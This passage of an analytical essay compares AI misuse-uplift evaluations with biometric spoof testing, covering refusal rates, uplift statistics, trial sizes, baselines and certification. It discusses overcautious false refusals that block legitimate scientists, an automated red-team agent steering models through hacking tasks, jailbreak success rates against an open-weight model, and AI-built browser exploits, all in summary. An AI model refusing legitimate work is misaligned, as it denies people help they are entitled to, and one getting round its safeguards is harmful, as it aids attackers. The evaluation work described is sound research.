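For the same June card, Anthropic measured how often Fable 5 refused requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. With its classifiers running, the model refused 0.49 per cent of them on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 per cent in September, but Anthropic ran that test without the classifiers, so the two figures don't show that false refusals became rarer.

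Both figures probably understate the problem for scientists. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the launch announcement, says the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. That isn't a false refusal rate, because it counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while keeping virology and toxicology off limits. If Anthropic could drop so many blocks and still keep the ones it considered essential, most of the earlier ones had probably stopped harmless work.

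The rate also depends on who counts as legitimate. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to block that use. Blocking a virologist's vaccine question is then not an error, because the company blocks some dual-use biology on purpose. A spoof tester would count the virologist as a genuine user whom the system rejected. Evaluators could publish both rates, one judged against the company's policy and the other against the user's actual purpose.

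### The same three rates, different uplift

Suppose evaluators test one model on two hacking tasks, with 100 attackers in each group. The figures are invented.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Let-through rate | 5% | 5% |
| False refusal rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Completion rate with the model | 12% | 12% |
| Completion rate without it | 11% | 1% |
| Uplift | 1 point | 11 points |

Nearly everyone who succeeded on the first task could have done so without the model, while nearly every success on the second depended on it. An evaluator who had only the first three rows couldn't tell the tasks apart.

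Misuse evaluators could skip the baseline arm, as spoof testers do, only if they first showed that practically nobody can complete the task unaided.

One of Anthropic's automated tests from June illustrates the difference. An AI agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards tried to steer a target model through short hacking tasks, and could start again whenever the target blocked it. The agent got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7. That is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are stronger. But Anthropic had chosen tasks that models of about Opus 4.7's ability could usually complete, so the agent could probably have done most of them by itself. The three targets may each have given it almost no uplift.

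A human attacker can also switch models. If Fable 5 blocks him, he can try Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's 5 per cent figure no longer describes his chances.

### Differences and ratios

Evaluators can express uplift as a risk difference or a risk ratio. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it,

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀.

A ratio of 2 can describe very different changes:

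| Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 points | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points | 50 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 points | 400 |

Estimating harm requires the difference between attackers' success rates with and without the model, because the extra harm is roughly the number of attackers, times that difference, times the harm from each success. Even one extra success may be intolerable if the attack uses a pandemic virus. The ratio of the two rates may be more useful for applying a trial's result to other people. If real attackers are less able than the trial's participants, the difference will probably shrink, while the ratio might stay about the same.

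Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio partly because it has no units, so they think it can be compared across tasks with different measures. They suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. But the ratio can't reach 5 if more than 20 per cent of people complete the task unaided. For example, a model that raised the success rate from 25 to 100 per cent would have a ratio of only 4.

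Ratios of expert ratings are even less reliable. If graders score plans from 1 to 5 and the average rises from 2 to 4, the ratio is 2. If they number the same five grades from 0 to 4, the average rises from 1 to 3 and the ratio becomes 3.

A difference in percentage points can also mislead if the baseline is missing. The 18-point gain among novices that Aguirre and colleagues found on their easiest attack chain would be a tenfold increase if 2 per cent of the comparison group had finished, but only a 36 per cent increase if half had. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues' results gave a wide interval for the ratio, but in percentage points they are compatible with anything from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The same nine successes could be reported as "AI may have more than doubled success" or "AI added at most 7 points". Evaluators should therefore publish the number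 of people and successes in each group, so that readers can calculate either measure.

Some evaluators replace the baseline arm with the participants' own guesses. In one of the Mythos 5.2 exercises that Mowshowitz describes, 13 of 16 people thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. If all 16 finished with it, and the other three could have done so without it, the ratio would be 5.3, just above the example threshold of 5. If one more person had thought they could finish without the model, the ratio would have been 4.

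### Trials with safeguards on and off

A trial with three groups could separate what a model can contribute from what its safeguards prevent. Suppose 5 per cent of people succeed without the model, 7 per cent with the ordinary version and 15 per cent with a version that has no safeguards. The version without safeguards would then raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the safeguards would prevent 8 of those points.

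| Comparison | Uplift | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards against no model | 10 points | The help available to someone who defeats the safeguards or steals the model |
| Safeguards against no model | 2 points | The help from the product as released |
| No safeguards against safeguards | 8 points | The help that the safeguards prevent |

In this example the safeguards remove 80 per cent of the uplift. The published trials of novices have had only two groups each, which is too few for this calculation.

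Hong and colleagues used models with no safety classifiers enabled, so classifiers weren't the reason AI helped so little with the central laboratory tasks. The same models with classifiers would presumably have helped no more, so the result is reassuring about them too. If the trial had found a large uplift, though, it wouldn't have shown that the released products were dangerous, because their classifiers might have prevented most of it.

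RAND's hacking trial left the safeguards on, so a clear gain would have meant that the models helped despite them. The small and mostly insignificant gains it found are harder to interpret, because the models may have been unable to help or the safeguards may have blocked their help. Half of the AI users got refusals, and about a fifth of the AI group needed three or more follow-ups. Comparing these people with the rest of the AI group wouldn't show which explanation is right, since people who ask for more dangerous things get more refusals and may also be better hackers.

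The result of a trial with safeguards on also depends on how hard the participants try to get round them. A paid volunteer may give up after two refusals where a criminal might keep trying. The UK's AI Security Institute told Anthropic that its specialists needed only a few hours to find a way to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking, although they couldn't yet get it to carry out long attacks reliably. Evaluators could give a fourth group the safeguarded model and the best known way round its safeguards. That group's results would show how much uplift returns once someone publishes the method.

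"Safeguards off" can also mean more than one thing. Switching off the classifiers leaves a model's refusal training in place. Because refusals had lowered some scores, Anthropic generally uses a "helpful-only" version without that training in its uplift trials, though even this version occasionally refused. Anthropic suspects that some faults, such as overoptimistic plans, may be worse in this version than in the released model, so the comparison could underestimate how much the released model would help without its safeguards.

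Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, would suit such a trial because they differ only in their safeguards. Evaluators with access to both could randomly assign people to Fable, Mythos or neither. Mythos still has some safeguards, so the trial would measure only what Fable's additional ones prevent.

A block doesn't always leave the user without help, because on most interfaces Fable 5.1 passed flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently across its hacking tests, and concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on such tasks relative to Opus 4.8. An attacker who had no AI before would still gain whatever help Opus 4.8 provides. A trial should keep the switch to Opus 4.8 enabled, because real users experience it, and record how often it happens.

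### Reporting the most helpful method

Just as spoof testers report the most successful species in each band, misuse evaluators could report the largest uplift at each effort level. Suppose three low-skill ways of using a model give uplifts of 1, 2 and 12 points, and three that need more skill give 6, 7 and 8. A beginner who hears about the best low-skill method gains 12 points, which is more than a skilled attacker gains from any of the higher-skill methods. Reporting only the averages, 5 and 7 points, would make the low-skill methods look less worrying.

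As with effort points, the baseline should be the best attack available without the model. Suppose a model raises success from 1 to 13 per cent with one method and from 30 to 38 per cent with another, and both need the same effort. The first has the larger uplift, but nobody would choose it, because the second already works 30 per cent of the time without AI. The uplift at that level is

(highest success rate with the model available) − (highest success rate without it),

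which is 38 − 30, or 8 points.

Picking the largest of several estimates tends to overstate uplift, because the largest is often the one that chance inflated most. Suppose a model doesn't help and 5 per cent of people succeed with or without it. If evaluators test six methods with 77 people in each group, and a separate baseline group for each method, the largest measured uplift will average about 4.5 percentage points. With 430 people in each group, it will still average about 2 points.

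The simplest correction is to run a second trial of the winning method with new people and report only the second result. The luck of the first trial doesn't carry over, so the new estimate isn't biased upward.

If a second trial is too expensive, evaluators can shrink the estimate towards the average. The usual formula is

corrected uplift = average + w × (measured uplift − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

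Here s is the typical random error in one estimate and τ is how much the true uplifts vary between methods. If both are 2 points, w is one half, so a measured uplift of 8 points becomes 5 when the average is 2. The weakness of this correction is that evaluators have to estimate τ from the same few methods.

They can also widen the intervals. For six methods, an interval of about 99.2 per cent for each gives at least 95 per cent confidence that all six intervals contain the true values. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected p-values together. That is sensible for deciding whether to investigate further, but a company that quotes the size of the largest uplift should still correct it for luck.

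### What it would cost

Most trials so far have been too small to measure moderate uplift. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a rise in success from 5 to 10 per cent, evaluators need

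n = 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430 people in each group,

or about 860 in all. A trial with 77 people in each group, roughly the size of Active Site's, would detect such a doubling only about one time in five.

Reporting each method separately multiplies the number of people needed. Six methods, each with its own baseline group, would need about 5,200 people, and 14 methods, the number of species in a FIDO test, would need about 12,000. Applying the strict correction for six comparisons would raise the six-method total to about 8,000, or 670 per group. FIDO's laboratories can reuse their 15 volunteers for all 14 species, but a person who has learned to grow cells with AI is no longer a novice for the next test.

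Laboratory work makes this even harder. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each participant, or 156 hours per person. At that rate, a trial of one method with 860 people would take about 134,000 hours in a laboratory.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the baseline and the size of the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95 per cent power, which raises the 430 people per group to about 715. At that power, detecting a fivefold rise from 5 to 25 per cent takes only about 76 people per group, but a fivefold rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent takes about 4,850. Counting successes is therefore least practical for the rarest ones, which might include the most dangerous attacks. Small effects also require large groups. Detecting the 2-point rise that remained with safeguards on in the earlier example would take about 2,200 people per group, even at 80 per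 cent power.

Showing that a model is safe requires a different test, because failing to find an uplift in a small trial proves little. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. If the baseline success rate is 5 per cent and the model adds nothing, about 325 people per group would usually be enough to show that it changes success by less than 5 percentage points in either direction. Ruling out only an increase of that size would take about 235 per group.

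### Getting more from fewer people

If all six methods are ways of doing the same task with the same starting skill, evaluators can compare them all against one baseline group, which cuts the total number of participants from about 5,200 to 3,000. But an unusually weak baseline group would then inflate all six measured uplifts.

They can save more where an agent does the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues already recommend testing the model alone, and define a synergy ratio:

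S = (person with AI) / (the better of person alone and AI alone).

If S is close to 1 because the agent does just as well without a person, evaluators could run the agent thousands of times and recruit people only for the baseline. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would then take about 150 people instead of 860. They would need to test the agent on many different targets, since a thousand runs against one computer mostly measure how hard that computer is to attack. This approach won't work for growing cells, at least until models can operate a laboratory.

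Another remedy is to score partial progress, as in the Active Site study. If AI raised people's average progress score by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest shift compared with the usual variation between people, about 175 people per group would be enough to detect it.

But partial progress matters only if it leads to finished attacks. Hong and colleagues registered an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. The AI group reached these more often in every task except making the virus, where it did slightly worse. In the later analysis of 22 steps, the AI group fell behind only on the final step of assembling DNA. A model that helps people start but not finish would raise progress scores without increasing the number of successful attackers.

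Evaluators can check this by recording what share of the people who reach each step go on to finish. If AI raises the share who reach the last step from 20 to 30 per cent, and a third of the people at that step usually succeed, evaluators might expect completion to rise from about 7 to 10 per cent. The 10 per cent estimate will be too high if the people who reach the last step only because of AI are less capable than those who would have reached it without AI.

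Pooled statistical models combine results from several tasks, so tasks with many successes help estimate the effect on tasks with few. For the three central laboratory tasks together, Hong and colleagues observed a ratio of 0.79, meaning fewer people finished with AI than without it. Their pooled model estimated 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78 per cent probability that AI helped. The pooled estimate differed in direction from the observed ratio because nine successes carry little information and AI users had done better on four of the five individual tasks. Whether 1.32 is closer to the truth than 0.79 depends on whether help with handling liquids and growing cells predicts help with making a virus.

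Pooling also makes it harder to find the most helpful method. It pulls unusual results towards the average, most strongly when they are based on few data. This removes much of the luck from the largest estimate, but if an AI model really were dangerous for just one rarely tested method, pooling would make the danger look smaller. Evaluators who pool results should therefore also publish the separate results and retest any outliers.

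Vaccaro and colleagues propose cutting costs further by forecasting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × (first benchmark) + β₂ × (second benchmark) + …,

with the weights β estimated from earlier trials. Evaluators would then save human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast exceeds a set limit. So far there are too few comparable trials to estimate the weights well, and the 2025 models did much better on biology questions than their users did in the laboratory. For now, such a forecast would be more useful for choosing which method to test next than for deciding that a model needs no trial.

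## Where does the comparison break down?

Effort points and error rates may not mean the same thing in misuse evaluation as they do in spoof testing. Both fields have incomplete lists of attacks, so that gap doesn't set them apart. The remedies below are proposals unless a source is named.

### A more capable product can be more dangerous

A spoof detector only defends against attacks, while an AI model can also help attackers. If a manufacturer improves the detector in a phone, a thief's photo may work less often, and the new detector won't help him print a better one. But a new AI model with stricter safeguards can still leave attackers better off, because the help it gives may also have improved.

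Suppose an old model's safeguards let through half of all attackers, and its help raises their success rate by 2 percentage points. A new model's safeguards let through only a tenth, but its help raises their success rate by 20 points. Averaged over all attackers, the old model's uplift is 1 point (0.5 × 2) and the new model's is 2 points (0.1 × 20). The uplift has doubled even though the let-through rate has fallen by four fifths. Repeated tries widen the gap between the models. If each attacker makes five independent tries, 97 per cent get past the old safeguards and 41 per cent get past the new ones, so the uplifts are about 1.9 and 8.2 points.

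GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a real case of strong abilities with weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards, though this comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. The let-through rate would be far less worrying if GLM-5.3 couldn't build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues found that it can, an ability they had first seen in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier.

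More capable models also help defenders. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a published fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent releases. These attacks could have stolen files and passwords from users who merely loaded a malicious web page.

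Evaluators can deal with the double role by measuring a model's safeguards separately from the help it gives without them, as in the three-group trial in the previous section. The double role then does little damage to the method, but evaluators still can't certify a model on its let-through rate alone. For an open-weight model, the trial without safeguards matters more, because users can remove the safeguards.

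### Nobody can carry out the worst attacks to see if they work

Under the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an attempt to unlock a device should take no more than 30 seconds, and the device either accepts the fake or rejects it. The test closely resembles the crime, since a thief with a gelatin finger would also be trying to open the phone. An evaluator of generative AI can't test an attack with a dangerous virus this directly, because that would mean releasing the virus to see whether it spreads.

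Evaluators therefore use proxies, which are safer tasks that call for similar skills. In the Active Site trial, novices made a harmless virus in a laboratory that others had built and stocked. They worked on the steps as separate tasks, some of which were simplified. Hong and colleagues caution that success on those tasks wouldn't show that a participant could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

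A proxy can also measure the wrong thing. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* gives the example of phishing, in which criminals use fake emails to steal passwords or money. Researchers have tested whether models write convincing emails, but the paper cites Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a test of convincing writing measures an improvement that many scammers don't want.

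Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions to calculate how similar they are. As an example of a sufficient result, they suggest an R² above 0.25 on new data, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance.

An R² of 0.25 is a low bar. With a single proxy, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. A group that scored one standard deviation above average on the proxy would be expected to score half a standard deviation above average on the other task, with a 95 per cent range from 1.2 standard deviations below average to 2.2 above. The last step, extrapolating from safe tasks to the dangerous one, also remains untested because nobody is allowed to run the dangerous task.

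Spoof testers also use proxies to some extent, since unlocking a phone isn't the same as emptying its owner's bank account. In hacking, evaluators can often run the real attack on their own machines, as Ament and colleagues did with Firefox, so the completion rate means nearly the same thing as it does in a test with a fake finger.

The comparison has a serious weakness for biological weapons. An evaluator can report how many people made a harmless virus with a model's help, but shouldn't present that figure as the share who could make a weapon.

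### Volunteers are poor stand-ins for attackers

In a FIDO test, 15 volunteers provide their fingerprints or faces, and the laboratory's staff act as the attackers. For security evaluations, ISO/IEC avoids having to account for differences in the staff's skill by assuming the best possible fake.

Evaluators can't simply copy this worst-case assumption in uplift trials. The most skilled attackers may succeed without a model, so a trial of experts could show almost no uplift even if the model helped beginners a lot. Evaluators need participants who resemble the attackers the model would help most, but they don't know in advance who those attackers are.

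Researchers who want to know how terrorists might misuse AI can't recruit terrorists as participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that they have to guess which of terrorists' characteristics matter. It suggests recording participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI, and warns that AI company employees may have more technical skill than many attackers. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most laboratory studies to use college students, who are probably well motivated and already know how to use AI.

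Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, answered questions on topics like citizenship and military affiliation, and went through manual vetting. The study had 527 usable "red teams" (testers who play the attacker). That is a very large sample for this field, but someone planning an attack would probably avoid a study that vets its participants.

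A trial's rules also make volunteers behave differently from real attackers. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. It barred them from studying the tasks outside the sessions, posting questions in forums or asking anyone for help. A determined attacker could read at night, recruit a friend who knows biology and carry on after eight weeks. The restrictions applied to both groups, so they don't necessarily bias the comparison between them, but they could if a model is most useful for planning at home. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

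Volunteers also learn during a study. In Zhang and colleagues' study of biology questions, people with AI scored higher over time on most sets of problems, while the scores of people without it hardly changed. The measured uplift therefore depends on how long participants work. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much training, tool support and repeated practice participants get, and varying these where possible. Evaluators could then plot success against hours worked instead of reporting one rate.

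The difference between study participants and real attackers weakens the comparison moderately. Recording participants' experience helps others interpret the results, but the success rate among students could still be higher or lower than the rate among terrorists. Terrorists may be more determined and have more time, but they may also be less skilled or lack a laboratory.

### When the model does better alone

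Effort levels describe what a person has to know and how long they have to work. That makes sense for a silicone mask, which somebody has to make, but less so when a model can do the task by itself, perhaps better than the person using it.

Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had AI with models that answered the same questions alone:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology problems | 25.3% | 49.2% |
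| LAB-Bench, on laboratory research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Problems about human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology problems, the novices might have almost doubled their score if they had copied a model's answers. Most tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices did better than any model alone, but a few participants had found its questions online, which may have helped.

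A trial of novices can therefore underestimate the help available to an attacker who simply trusts the model. For digital tasks, evaluators could use the better of the two results:

uplift = max(person with AI, AI alone) − person without AI.

This correction suits only tasks that end with an answer or a working program.

A harder problem is that the effort scale doesn't count the cost of computing. The Firefox attack needed only about $1,000 of it, according to Ament and colleagues. If a layman could start such an agent with ordinary equipment and public information, and it finished within a day, the attack would score 0 for time, expertise, knowledge and equipment under Common Criteria's points, whether the computing cost $10 or $100,000. The low score would correctly reflect how little skill these attacks take, but it would no longer separate attacks that a teenager could afford from those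 that only a criminal gang could.

Money could take the place of skill. ISO/IEC's definition of attack potential already includes the attacker's resources, and iBeta's levels already limit the cost of materials. Evaluators could add a factor for the expected cost of one success:

cost per success = cost of one run / success rate.

An agent that costs $200 per run and succeeds a fifth of the time would cost $1,000 per success. Because computing prices change, evaluators should also record how much computing the agent used so that others can recalculate the cost later.

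Even in the Firefox example, a human attacker still has to put the malicious page online, draw people to it, and use the stolen passwords without getting caught. The old factors still work for those steps. But a scale of human skill is already losing its meaning for the parts of an attack that an agent can do alone, and it will probably lose more as agents improve. This is a reason to keep effort grading and add a cost factor to the scale.

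### "Without the model" keeps changing

The closest thing to a baseline in a spoof test is a stranger's own face, which hardly changes from year to year. In an uplift trial, the baseline is what people can do with the internet, which now includes a great deal of AI.

Researchers try to keep AI out of the internet-only group with filters or, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a search setting that leaves out AI summaries. Still, 4 of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, though excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. A firewall also can't remove every web page written with a chatbot. If researchers did remove all traces of AI, they would be testing people on an internet that real attackers no longer use.

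Open-weight models change the baseline more. An attacker who can't get the newest closed model can download an open one that is only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. By that measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research organisation METR to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete.

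| What the measure covers | Date in 2026 | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best model overall (Raschka) | 3 December | 93 days |
| General ability, best American model (Raschka) | 3 December | 177 days |
| Hacking (Barry) | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September | About 4.4 months |

Even a single measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones changes over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. By Mozilla's figures, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11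 months, but the trends may well not continue, because new closed releases keep restoring the gap.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose 5 per cent of people complete an attack without AI, 20 per cent with the best open-weight model and 26 per cent with a new closed model. The closed model's uplift is 21 percentage points over no AI but 6 over the open model. A few months later, a new open model also reaches 26 per cent. The closed model's uplift over the best open model is now zero, although attackers who use the closed model succeed as often as before.

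A baseline that is updated as the technology improves can also hide a gradual increase in attackers' success rate. If five successive models raise that rate from 5 to 25 per cent in steps of 4 points, each developer can truthfully report a small uplift over the previous model, even though together the models have added 20 points.

Both baselines are useful. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the models already available, while a government preparing for attacks needs to know how much AI as a whole has changed the threat. Evaluators could therefore run one group without AI and another with the best open-weight model, and name the models and the date. This makes trials larger and means that results go out of date sooner, but the comparison with spoof testing still holds. However, an uplift figure can't be interpreted without a dated baseline, while an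 error rate for gelatin fingers can.

### How many people try, and how bad is one success?

The FIDO Alliance can accept a 7 per cent success rate for a type of fake partly because each success unlocks only one phone, and the thief usually has to be holding it. Phones also limit the number of tries. Neither limit applies to an open-weight model, which an attacker can run as often as he can afford.

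Whether a test result is good enough depends on how severe the harm would be. Even if 150 independent tries all fail, as many as about 25 out of 1,000 attackers could still succeed. A phone company might accept that rate for unlocked phones, but nobody would accept even one success if the result were a deliberate pandemic.

One successful attack can also work on many victims. Once the Firefox attack works, the attacker can use it on everyone who visits his page with a vulnerable version of the browser. Firefox has about 200 million users, but only a small share of them would ever load the page. That share depends on how he attracts visitors, which the test of the model doesn't measure.

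The estimate of extra harm in the previous section took the number of attackers as fixed, but a model may increase it without making anyone more successful. If 1,000 people attempt a fraud and 5 per cent succeed, there are 50 victims. If a model makes the fraud look so easy that 3,000 people attempt it, still with a 5 per cent success rate, there are 150. The uplift per attempt is zero, but the harm has tripled. When the number of attackers changes too, the comparison becomes

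extra harm = (attackers × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product, without AI).

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* makes a similar criticism of hacking tests. It argues that risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences, while tests of a model's ability cover only the hazard and part of the frequency estimate. Whether criminals adopt a tool also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people at once, is easy to use and gets past existing defences.

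The paper's evidence comes from phishing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group's count fell suddenly after March 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. This suggests that the supply of addresses limited phishing more than the work of writing emails did. The paper also notes a striking absence of documented cases of criminals causing harm with subtly altered images that fool AI vision systems, despite a decade of research on such images. People who wanted to fool these systems typically did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

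Those observations date from January 2025 or earlier and are a poor guide to what attackers do now. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the moment the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and Lambert warns against reading too much into thefts from cryptocurrency companies, which hackers have robbed for years. The wave is a reason to stop assuming that criminals adopt AI slowly, but it doesn't provide the number of attackers, which the formula needs.

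Spoof tests, like misuse evaluations, don't estimate how much crime will occur. A bank combines the laboratory error rate with its own records of how many people attempt fraud and how much each success costs. For common crimes such as phishing, misuse evaluators could likewise supply test results for others to combine with police and company counts, although those counts are patchy.

The comparison with spoof testing is weakest for a pandemic caused with AI's help, because there are no records of how often people attempt one. Experts would have to guess how many people might try, and the harm from one success is so large that the risk estimate would depend mostly on their guess. Error rates could still help evaluators compare safeguards or find the way of using a model that helps attackers most, but a low rate wouldn't show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

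## Who would run such tests, and what would a pass mean?

Someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, because a laboratory can't measure that. Someone also has to choose the tests and decide whether a product has passed. The FIDO Alliance divides these jobs among several parties, while AI developers often do most of them themselves.

### How a fingerprint reader gets its certificate

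Under the certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024), a company that wants a certificate for a new fingerprint reader applies to the Alliance and signs a contract with an accredited laboratory of its choice. The laboratory writes a test plan, which the Alliance's secretariat, a group of biometrics experts, has to approve. After the test, the laboratory reports its results and the secretariat decides whether to certify the reader. The laboratory may not tell the company whether the reader has been certified.

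The laboratory must itself be accredited. The FIDO Alliance's rules (2019) require it to meet ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories, and to have two years' experience of tests on people. It must renew its accreditation every three years. Its testers take a training course and an exam, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Laboratory Accreditation Process*. Accreditations from other schemes can count towards the requirements. iBeta, for example, also holds one from a US government programme, according to its *Independent Biometrics Testing & Certifications*.

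### Who hires the laboratory?

A laboratory has a commercial reason to please the vendor that hires it. Several FIDO Alliance rules limit this conflict of interest. A laboratory may not test a product it helped to design, and a vendor may not own a laboratory without the Alliance's agreement. Laboratories that apply for accreditation must also disclose what share of their revenue comes from each of their ten largest vendor customers, so the Alliance can see whether a laboratory depends heavily on one of them.

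The secretariat's approval of the fakes is probably the most important protection. FIDO accepts results from any accredited laboratory, so without central control, companies could look for the laboratory whose fakes are easiest to detect.

The FIDO Alliance requires each laboratory to report how much spoofing experience each tester has and how many people took on more than one role. Experience matters because stopping a beginner's fakes is weak evidence that a fingerprint reader is secure. The laboratory also logs every interaction with the product, including practice attempts. The vendor never receives this log, but the Alliance can ask to see it, which makes it riskier for a laboratory to leave out an awkward result.

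Other rules favour the vendor. The laboratory may run debugging sessions on the product before the official test, so it can earn money both from helping the product pass and from testing it. The vendor gets the recipes in advance and sees the report before the Alliance does. Only the vendor may show that report to anyone else.

The Alliance publishes a list of certified products, apart from some confidential ones, but its reports on applications don't name vendors. A customer therefore can't tell whether a product missing from the list failed the test or never took it. This secrecy would matter more if vendors could retake the test without disclosing that they had failed. A product with a 57 per cent chance of passing a single test would have an 82 per cent chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

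### When the developer is also the examiner

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a new chemical or biological weapon. The table compares how Anthropic reached this finding with how FIDO certifies a fingerprint reader.

| | Fingerprint reader | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
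| Who sets the limit? | FIDO's working groups | Anthropic |
| Who chooses the tests? | The laboratory, with the secretariat's approval | Anthropic |
| Who runs them? | The laboratory | Anthropic, with outside experts as participants and graders |
| Who decides the result? | The secretariat | Anthropic |
| Who may release the full results? | The vendor | Anthropic |

The outside review that urged Anthropic to do more tests with people agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably stays below the threshold, but objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Some of the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, and only three judged the model's help with chemical weapons.

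The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, made the model look weaker than it is. People had two to three hours, worth several hundred dollars at the salaries Anthropic pays such scientists. The model could use up to one million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If the model failed for lack of resources, the test understated its ability, just as a spoof test with a badly made gelatin finger understates how easily a sensor can be fooled.

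The reviewers' strongest objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of this risk, although it had given outside groups a nearly final version of the model to test for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own against people's wishes. They had only public documents, so they couldn't rule out a private check. Anthropic may be right that some uplift trials would be unlikely to change its assessment, but an outsider with access to the evidence should be able to check that.

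No AI developer controlled the design of RAND's trial for the UK's AI Security Institute or of the Active Site trial, so the testers were arguably more independent than a spoof-testing laboratory that works under contract to the vendor. But no equivalent of FIDO's secretariat keeps these organisations' tasks and baselines comparable.

### Auditors and regulators

The United States is moving towards voluntary outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 six companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls the accord "morally binding" and says it leaves room for federal legislation later.

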